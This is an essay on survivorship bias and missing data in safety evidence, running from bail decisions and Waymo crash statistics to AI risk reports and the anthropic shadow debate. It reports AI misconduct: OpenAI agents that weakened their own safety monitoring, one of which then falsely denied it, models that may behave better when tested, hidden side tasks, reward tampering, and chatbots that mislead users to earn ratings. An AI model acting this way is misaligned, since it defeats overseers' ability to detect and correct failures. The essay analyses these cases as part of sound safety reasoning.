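Their measure of a seller's quality is the share of all sales that received a positive rating, so it also counts customers who left no rating. Two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative would both appear to be 99% positive. If one made 120 sales and the other 150, they would score 82.5% and 66% on this measure. Like Wald's method, this works because the total is known, in this case to eBay. A chatbot company also knows how many conversations took place, but a missing rating is less informative if only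 a few users in a hundred ever press the rating button, compared with about 65% of eBay buyers who leave feedback.

### When a decision hides its own outcome

Labels can also be missing because of a decision. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

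Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records. The judge notices that 40 of them seem evasive and keeps them in jail. Of the 60 released, 6 fail to return. A model trained on these outcomes will predict a 10% failure rate for everyone with such a record. If half of the evasive defendants would have failed to return, a court that followed the model and released all 100 would have 26 failures instead of the predicted 10.

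The judge's good decisions made the defendants look safer than they were, and collecting more cases from the same judge would not correct this. The same thing happens when a human overseer blocks an AI agent's most dangerous actions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this as a current problem for AI in high-stakes settings, because the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system would change.

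Some methods for handling selective labels use cases on which decision-makers disagree, since a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict one would jail. For the worst risks, decision-makers may all agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats experts' agreement on a case as a sign that they are right. This replaces the missing outcome with their judgement, which may be reasonable when they know the danger well.

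### Why skipping unseen cases makes the error worse

The shop that ignored its sold-out days got stuck at 75 loaves when average demand was 100. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* gives the general formula, for a system that reserves computing capacity for AI services. With demand $D$ and reserved capacity $A$, a system that skips its shortages moves its estimate of average demand towards

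$$(1-\rho)\,E[D] + \rho\,E[D \mid D \le A] ,$$

where $\rho$ is the weight it gives to new data and the rest comes from old, complete records. The second average is too low because it leaves out the busiest periods.

The shop would do worse if demand were spread evenly between 0 and 200 loaves and it used only new data. Starting with 100 loaves, it would record average demand of 50 on the days it did not sell out. It would then stock 50, record an average of 25, and keep cutting its stock towards zero. Giving half the weight to old, complete records would stop the decline at about 67 loaves.

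Chatbot ratings could produce a similar spiral, although the paper does not study them. If a chatbot serves some people badly and they leave, its average rating goes up. Training on the remaining ratings could make the chatbot worse for people like them, and more of those people would leave.

The paper's remedy is to learn from the shortages as well. When capacity runs out, the system estimates how much demand it missed by assuming that demand follows a bell curve. It applies a larger penalty the longer the shortages continue. On demand records from Alibaba, this reduced service degradation by up to 50% compared with other methods. But the system can always detect when it has run out of capacity, whereas a chatbot company may not know that a user was harmed if the user doesn't report it. A bell curve fitted to ordinary days would also assign almost no probability to a disaster.

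### Rating disasters that never happened

A defender of human feedback can reply that a label is a judgement, so it doesn't need a real outcome. Nobody has to watch a car go over a cliff to know it would be bad. If people can label imagined disasters, training can include catastrophes that have never occurred.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then generates imaginary episodes and asks a person to label what happens in them as good, unsafe or neutral. To make good use of the person's time, it searches for episodes with very high or very low predicted rewards, episodes on which several reward models disagree, and episodes unlike those already labelled. If the person labels an episode with a high predicted reward as unsafe,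 developers have found a mistake in the reward model before any agent could exploit it.

One test was a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training but close to it in the final test. ReQueST's reward model identified 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models learned only from episodes in the training environment failed 75% of the time, since they had rarely encountered the trap. The test was easy for ReQueST because the "person" was a program that had the trap's location, and ReQueST could query it about any point on the map.

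Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. Their agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the learned simulator, then 10 hours watching clips it generated and drawing curves to rate each moment. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of its falls during training were the contractors' mistakes. The ordinary learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it then collected all three apples, while ReQueST collected about two.

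Rahtz and colleagues then removed every exploratory episode that contained a fall, retrained the simulator and collected new ratings. The agent's safety did not change significantly. This is good evidence that a system can learn to avoid a catastrophe that is absent from its data. The contractors knew what a cliff was and had instructions to give negative scores when the agent got close to the edge, so the simulator did not need to show a fall.

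Liang and colleagues apply a similar idea to advice. Their method, hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what would happen after the conversation, such as whether the television the customer bought turns out to have 8K resolution. The evaluator sees this outcome before comparing conversations. In the simulated shop, the average payoff was +0.18 with hindsight and −0.71 without it.

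They also tested chatbots trained in these two ways with 200 people, who each completed one of ten shopping tasks. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
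| True payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so no one could have used them to tell which chatbot was misleading people. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies came from a prepared set, but the difference in regret was large.

### How good is the forecast?

A system can learn from an imagined disaster only if the simulator generates it or the rater foresees it. The cliff was a favourable case because the agent approached it gradually. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest that a simulator could learn from dropped plastic cups instead, though it would have to predict correctly that porcelain breaks.

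Simulators can have the same survivorship bias as the data they learn from. The two driving world models that generated only about 10% of imminent crashes would have shown a human rater mostly safe endings, so the rater would have approved the paths that led to the crashes. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data for ReQueST's simulator may involve visiting unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, but a developer facing a new kind of catastrophe has no records of it.

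Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight simulation can help even when the simulator makes mistakes. The simulator's predictions do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so making the customer too optimistic does not raise the chatbot's ratings. Their results support this for moderate errors: when they used a smaller, less accurate model as the simulator, the average payoff fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But removing the incentive to mislead does not add outcomes that the simulator leaves out. If it never predicts a house fire, an honest chatbot can still get high ratings for wiring advice that causes one.

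The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two outcomes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it takes about 530 steps to bring this limit below 1. If the worst reward is −10,000, it takes about 1,375. Longer simulations can therefore deal with delayed disasters at a manageable cost, provided that the simulated steps are accurate.

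Rare disasters are harder to include. The 10,000 training comparisons in the shop experiment cover 20,000 conversations. If one conversation in a million led to a catastrophe, even a perfect simulator would have only about a 2% chance of producing one in that sample. Searching for bad outcomes, as ReQueST does, makes them much easier to find. But $p$, the probability of a catastrophe, can't be estimated from the resulting labels, or from the accident videos used to train the driving model.

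Selective labels can even appear inside the simulation. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher the customer bought, so the customer never learned about the cheaper one and had no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

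More capable AI systems could make these judgements harder. ReQueST requires people to recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognise. A rater would then label the tampering as good behaviour, and training would reinforce it.

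## What does a clean safety record show?

A long run without a catastrophe puts an upper limit on how often catastrophes happen. The limit is easy to calculate, but it is often too high to be reassuring. It also assumes that a catastrophe would have appeared in the record and that future uses will resemble past ones, and these assumptions may not hold for AI systems.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, so one outcome does not change the chance of another. The chance of $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

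$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 .$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

By the statistical rule of three, three million uses without a failure put the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about one in a million. At that rate, a system used a billion times a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but three million clean uses are too few to show it.

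Lowering the bound to one failure a day would require three billion uses without a failure. At a billion uses a day, that would take three days, but the developer would be testing the system on the public. A single failure would raise the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask a slightly different question: how long will a program keep working if it has already run for a time $t_0$ without failing? For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they give the chance of a further time $t$ without failure as

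$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t} .$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is even, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

Engineers usually have some opinion of a system before testing it, since they know how they designed it and how similar systems performed. This knowledge can justify more confidence than the formula gives, but then most of the confidence comes from the knowledge rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but who will test it for only 1,000 hours. The observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

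### When the log misses failures

Now suppose that only a fraction $r$ of catastrophes would reach the log. The chance that a use produces a recorded catastrophe is $pr$, so a clean log limits $pr$ to $3/n$, and the bound on the failure rate becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nr} .$$

If $r$, the chance that a failure is logged, is 0.1, three million clean uses show only that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, which allows up to 10,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. If $r$ is 0, the log would be clean however often the system failed, so we can learn nothing from it. A developer whose recorder never survives a crash is in this position, and so is anyone looking for past disasters that would have left no observers.

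It is impossible to estimate $r$ from a clean log alone, so the estimate has to come from another source. Based on NHTSA's crash data, a carmaker that learned only of crashes in which an airbag deployed would have an $r$ of 0.18 for police-reported crashes, and its bound would be about 5.6 times the rule-of-three bound.

A developer can sometimes avoid estimating $r$ by counting missing runs as catastrophes. If 10 runs in a million return no data and the rest are clean, ignoring the 10 gives an upper bound of 3 in a million. Counting all 10 as catastrophes raises the bound to about 17 in a million, which is valid as long as the other runs really ended well.

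Doubt about the log also limits how much a reviewer can learn from a longer record. A reviewer might think there is a 50% chance that a system is dangerous enough to have caused several catastrophes by now, and a separate 50% chance that the log is broken and would have missed them all. Of the four equally likely cases, a long clean record rules out only the one where the system is dangerous and the log works. In the three that remain, the system is dangerous in one and the log is broken in two. The chance of danger therefore falls from a half to a third, while the chance of a broken log rises from a half to two-thirds. Another ten years of clean records would not change either number, but testing the log could.

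### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers faced these limits long before modern AI, because they wanted computers to control aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

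A standard this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical aircraft systems. If one such system on each of 1,000 aircraft met the requirement exactly, the fleet would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may have many critical systems.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find and remove the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

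Faster computers have since let engineers simulate very long tests cheaply, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks answers right or wrong can be trusted. If that program marks dangerous answers as correct, $r$ is low, and more tests won't raise it.

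They also object to being read as claiming a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. Testers may be able to show that a simple program has a very low failure rate by running it billions of times in realistic conditions. For an AI agent that works for days on unfamiliar tasks, each trial costs more and realistic conditions are harder to define.

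### Repeated trials and shared faults

Three million uses may amount to far fewer independent trials. Suppose they come from 1,000 companies that each repeat one task 3,000 times, and that each task either is always safe or always ends in failure. The record then contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous tasks is 3 in 1,000.

Shared faults can also make an average misleading. With a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in a million could mean 1,000 failures every day. But if every copy of the system has a flaw that the same event triggers, it could also mean a billion failures on one day in a million. A system that fails this way would almost certainly have a clean record for its first year.

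Butler and Finelli examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about once in 100 hours.

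Testing cannot establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for a century would probably never see this happen, so they might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program through a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably in part because some inputs are hard for everyone. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should expect some of the same correlation between failures, especially if the two models had similar training.

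### New versions and new uses

An update can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix could do. In their view, the failure record can justify high confidence in a fix only after the new version has run for a long time without trouble. Applied strictly, this standard sets $n$ back to zero after every update. That is too harsh for a small change to a well-understood part, but the developer then needs an argument that the change is small and can't get one from the clean record.

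AI companies may instead appeal to their past success, for which Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula. If a development method has produced $n$ products, all of them safe, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that the next one will be safe is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe models, the eleventh would still have a one-in-twelve chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini call their assumptions probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. This is a particular concern for AI, where companies release new models because they can do things the old ones could not.

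A safety record is likewise weaker evidence when a system is put to a new use. A chatbot's record of safely helping with a billion homework questions is little evidence about how it would run a chemical plant. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a measurement from one setting to the next.

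### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless taxis provide unusually good public data for testing these ideas. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years.

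By June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the national rate for human drivers, that distance would involve about three deaths, so a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard. With one death, the standard would rise to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately in its analysis, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles to test for a difference in death rates. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, measuring a human-level death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 32 times Waymo's total.

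For more common outcomes, Waymo has plenty of data. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if Waymo was lucky, the true expected number is unlikely to be above 9. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer severe crashes than human drivers on these streets.

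The last row includes deaths as well as serious injuries to avoid the kind of error Wald described. If a car turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of serious injuries alone would make it look safer. Waymo gives this reason for counting the two together.

Missing reports affect both sides of the comparison. NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo corrects the human injury rate upward, using an $r$ of 0.68. Without this, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on the correction. Waymo's own $r$ is probably close to 1 for crashes with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, because the law requires the company to report all of them and its cars carry many sensors. Its count of serious injuries is a little less certain, because Waymo takes it from police reports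 and marks a case "unknown" when it can't get a report in time.

Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes the institute's study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept those an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

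The researchers could not do the same for other driverless car companies. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. They counted 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage nobody can tell which company had the higher crash rate.

Waymo's record also has limits that more miles of the same kind would not remove. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways for a comparison, and none of the cities gets much snow. The analysis also pools many versions of the software, because each version alone has too few crashes to compare. Waymo notes that safety researchers often pool data this way and that recent versions account for more of the miles. Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about an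 update released last week. To assess updates, Waymo relies on separate tests before release, including simulation, which can estimate the risk of rare failures without waiting for them to happen.

### "No major incidents" in AI risk reports

AI developers have begun to publish reports on whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. But they have no baseline like the 58 expected crashes, so the absence of incidents is harder to interpret.

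Anthropic's 2025 pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the observed behaviour of deployed models as one of seven kinds of evidence, alongside tests of what the models could do and information about safeguards. METR agreed that the risk was very low. It also recommended better tracking of incidents and asked Anthropic how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors. The answer would help an outsider estimate $r$.

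METR itself relied on the absence of incidents in its next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents".

This is reasonable as one piece of evidence among several. People had used the model widely, so someone would probably have noticed if it often did something obviously disastrous. But a few weeks is a short time, and for an observer with no other information, five clean weeks would give only a 9% chance that the next year would also be clean.

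The kind of harm matters even more than the length of the record. Anthropic's report considers eight routes to sabotage, including hidden weaknesses in computer code and corrupted training data for future models. Harm from these routes could take months or years to appear, so $r$ may be close to zero during the first few weeks. Millions of clean conversations would then do little to lower the bound.

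METR also doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch everything. Its reviewers noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. They worried that a model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would make the tests unrepresentative of ordinary use. Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when instructed to. METR learned of problems with that experiment and thought the model's true ability was probably lower. Still, if models get better at hiding what they do, $r$ will fall, and a clean record will be weaker evidence of safety for each new model even if nothing else changes.

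According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its next major report that a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, it revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. It also raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The filter's log would have been clean for anything that fell into the gap, whether or not anyone was misusing the model.

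Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, and the disclosure makes the rest of the report more believable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report moderately reassuring overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that from the report alone. Outside access can help, particularly with AI agents that companies use internally, whose failures the public would not normally see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first attempt to assess the risks from such agents, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated.

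### OpenAI's incident disclosures

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 give some idea of how incomplete a public record can be. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public record at the end of June left out any of these cases that OpenAI had not yet disclosed.

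An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the government's record of such breaches could have looked clean because nobody had told it about this one. A cautious reader of any recent safety record should therefore leave out the last few months or assume a lower $r$ for them.

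Calculating a failure rate from the 19 cases would also require the number of agent runs and the share of incidents that OpenAI detected. The cases are also poor evidence that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has disclosed nothing, because looking harder for incidents and publishing more of them makes a company's record look worse.

Two later cases are a bigger problem for anyone relying on a clean log. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents could just have been harmlessly too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI discovered both cases, so its $r$ was not zero.

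The correction for missing reports uses a single $r$ for all failures, but an agent that weakens its monitoring makes its own later failures harder to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures while it is running, and agents switch it off before half of the most serious ones. For those failures, $r$ is about 0.5. If agents switched it off before every one, $r$ would be zero, but a developer who had tested the monitor only on ordinary mistakes would still believe it caught 99%.

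## Is our own survival so far evidence of safety?

Philosophers disagree about whether humanity's survival so far is evidence that a catastrophe that kills everyone is unlikely. Some argue that it isn't, because nobody could have survived to record such a catastrophe. Others argue that our being alive to check the record may itself be evidence. The better arguments favour counting survival as evidence, though it is very weak evidence about a technology as new as AI.

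### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years doesn't show that planet-killing disasters are extremely rare, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. In their view, our being alive doesn't even seem to rule out that something sterilizes the average region of the universe every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extraordinarily lucky.

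Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned this idea into a general argument about risk estimates. They argue that no observer can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, and that fewer observers will look back on one that probably kills everyone than its true frequency would suggest. Scientists estimate the chance of future asteroid impacts or giant eruptions from how often they happened before. Because all scientists are survivors, they conclude, these estimates will be too low. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

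Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions happen on 500 of them, and 50 of those keep their observers, as do the 500 planets without an eruption. So only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times higher. If $P$ is the chance of the catastrophe and $Q$ is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

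$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ} .$$

As $Q$ approaches zero, so does this share, whatever $P$ is. For events that would certainly cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

In a well-known safety argument, the physicists Hut and Rees reasoned that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at much higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues replied that this provides no comfort, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed.

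### Thomas's reply

Suppose that a fatal catastrophe has either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of happening in each period, and that you at first think the two rates are equally likely. The chance of surviving 100 periods is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, at the higher rate and $0.999^{100}$, or 90%, at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 2.5 to 1, and your probability for the higher rate should fall from 50% to 29%. But if someone shows you a planet that they picked because it survived, you would see a survivor at either rate, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and your probability for the higher rate should stay at 50%.

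In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that our situation is like the first calculation. His main example, Supervolcano, has one Earthling in each generation. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability $P$, and life survives each eruption with probability $Q$. Jack, a late Earthling, knows $Q$ and finds that eruptions preceded a certain fraction of past generations. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that $P$ is close to that fraction, just as if he were estimating the bias of a coin.

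Thomas thinks misleading analogies make the opposite view attractive. In one, Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns little about smaller fish from this, and Jack seems to be in the same position, since he could not have found a fatal eruption in his past. But suppose Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond contains no small fish. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone can't determine what she should believe.

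The other analogy is a case of survivorship bias. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence, even if their medical histories were identical to those of the first ten.

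Thomas makes three claims about Jack:

- Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal eruptions are rare.
- Given that life survived, the past frequency of eruptions points to a true rate that is higher than that frequency.
- These effects cancel, so the past frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

We can check this with the numbers from Ćirković and colleagues. Suppose life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption, and Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

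| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues described. But the first row favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Together they favour the observed frequency of 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. Thomas compares leaving out the first row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

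The cancellation is exact. The probability that life survives $n$ periods with $k$ eruptions is

$$\binom{n}{k} P^k (1-P)^{n-k} \times Q^k .$$

Everything before the multiplication sign is the usual formula for the probability of getting $k$ heads in $n$ coin flips. The last factor, $Q^k$, doesn't contain $P$, so it provides no evidence for one value of $P$ over another. The whole expression is highest when $P$ equals the observed frequency, $k/n$. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula in different symbols when they extend their model to several disasters.

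If there have been no eruptions at all, the observed frequency is zero and the true rate is probably higher. Thomas points out that the same is true of the frequency of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, so the underestimate has nothing to do with extinction. The rule of three applies to both cases.

### Is existence a special kind of evidence?

Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already reached a similar conclusion using an example in which nobody dies. On a set of imaginary planets, each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. Planets whose sky is still blue after a million years will have had fewer catastrophes than average, so their records understate the danger in the same way as the records of surviving planets. Yet once the inhabitants have counted their past catastrophes, the colour of the sky gives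 them no further information about how often catastrophes happen. A defender of the anthropic shadow therefore has to explain why existing should be treated differently, as evidence, from seeing a blue sky.

Crisford uses a thought experiment to test the idea that we should treat our existence as certain, and learn nothing from it, because nobody can observe their own non-existence. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would be just as willing to switch guns for a second round as to keep the one you have. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because one of the two shots must come from the dangerous gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the anthropic shadow in the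 comments, conceded that it looked incoherent to treat existence as certain when learning the odds but not when acting on them.

Thomas makes a related point by imagining Jill, who watches the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is ordinary evidence for her. She and Jack can share everything they know about the Earth's history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates of the eruption rate.

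Will Howard raised a practical objection to Thomas's paper in a discussion opened by Rose (2024), a forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and loses everything if a red one comes out. After many rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of losing. Every player who gets that far has seen only green balls, so everyone who trusts the record will draw again, even from a dangerous jar. Howard thought this was clearly irrational, but he withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that trusting the record was the best strategy. This strategy is best because far more survivors have safe jars than dangerous ones.

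### How should you count observers?

Thomas's reply still depends on a disputed assumption about how to reason when a chance event affects how many people exist. He holds that you should normally match your beliefs to the known chances, so the probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50% even if heads would lead to a much larger population. He expects this to be controversial. Two well-known alternatives are the self-sampling assumption, which treats you as a random observer from whichever world is real, and the self-indication assumption, which also gives more probability to worlds with more observers.

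The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions give the same answer in simple cases. A commenter named Trammell considered a planet whose risk of being destroyed after its first period is either 50% or 10%, with each equally likely at the start. For someone alive in the second period, the probability that the planet had the higher risk falls from 50% to 36% under both assumptions. Lukas Finnveden found a small difference when there are two such planets: 38.5% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. Trammell replied that the gap came from the doomsday argument, which is separate, much debated, and favours worlds with fewer observers. Finnveden found this convincing. Both figures are well below 50%, where a full anthropic shadow would leave the probability.

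Crisford found a way to get the full effect. There have to be a very large number of inhabited planets, and you have to think of yourself as a random member of a group containing only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Some such observers would exist at any realistic catastrophe rate, so being one of them would not be evidence of a low rate. But it is unclear what "the same point" would mean for an alien species, and the effect disappears if the group also includes earlier observers. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was no stranger than other puzzles about observers. Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for the rule the effect requires.

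*Learning Russian Roulette* describes an awkward consequence of treating survival as evidence. In its example, you remember playing many rounds with a six-chamber revolver and always surviving, while other players died about a sixth of the time. Each round you survive favours the theory that you alone are immune over the theory that you were lucky, by 6 to 5. After 100 rounds, the evidence favours immunity by more than 80 million to 1, yet it still seems foolish to play again. You could reply that immunity was too unlikely to begin with for even this much evidence to be enough, or that a faulty gun is a better explanation. But if immunity had any chance at all to begin with, enough rounds would eventually make it more likely than ordinary luck.

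### How much reassurance does survival provide?

For some cosmic risks, the dispute makes little practical difference. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided relying on our survival by looking for evidence that a catastrophe would not have erased. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, is harder to study because it would destroy every witness as it arrived. They reasoned that if it were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculated with 95% confidence that such events strike a given region less than once every 2.5 billion years on average.

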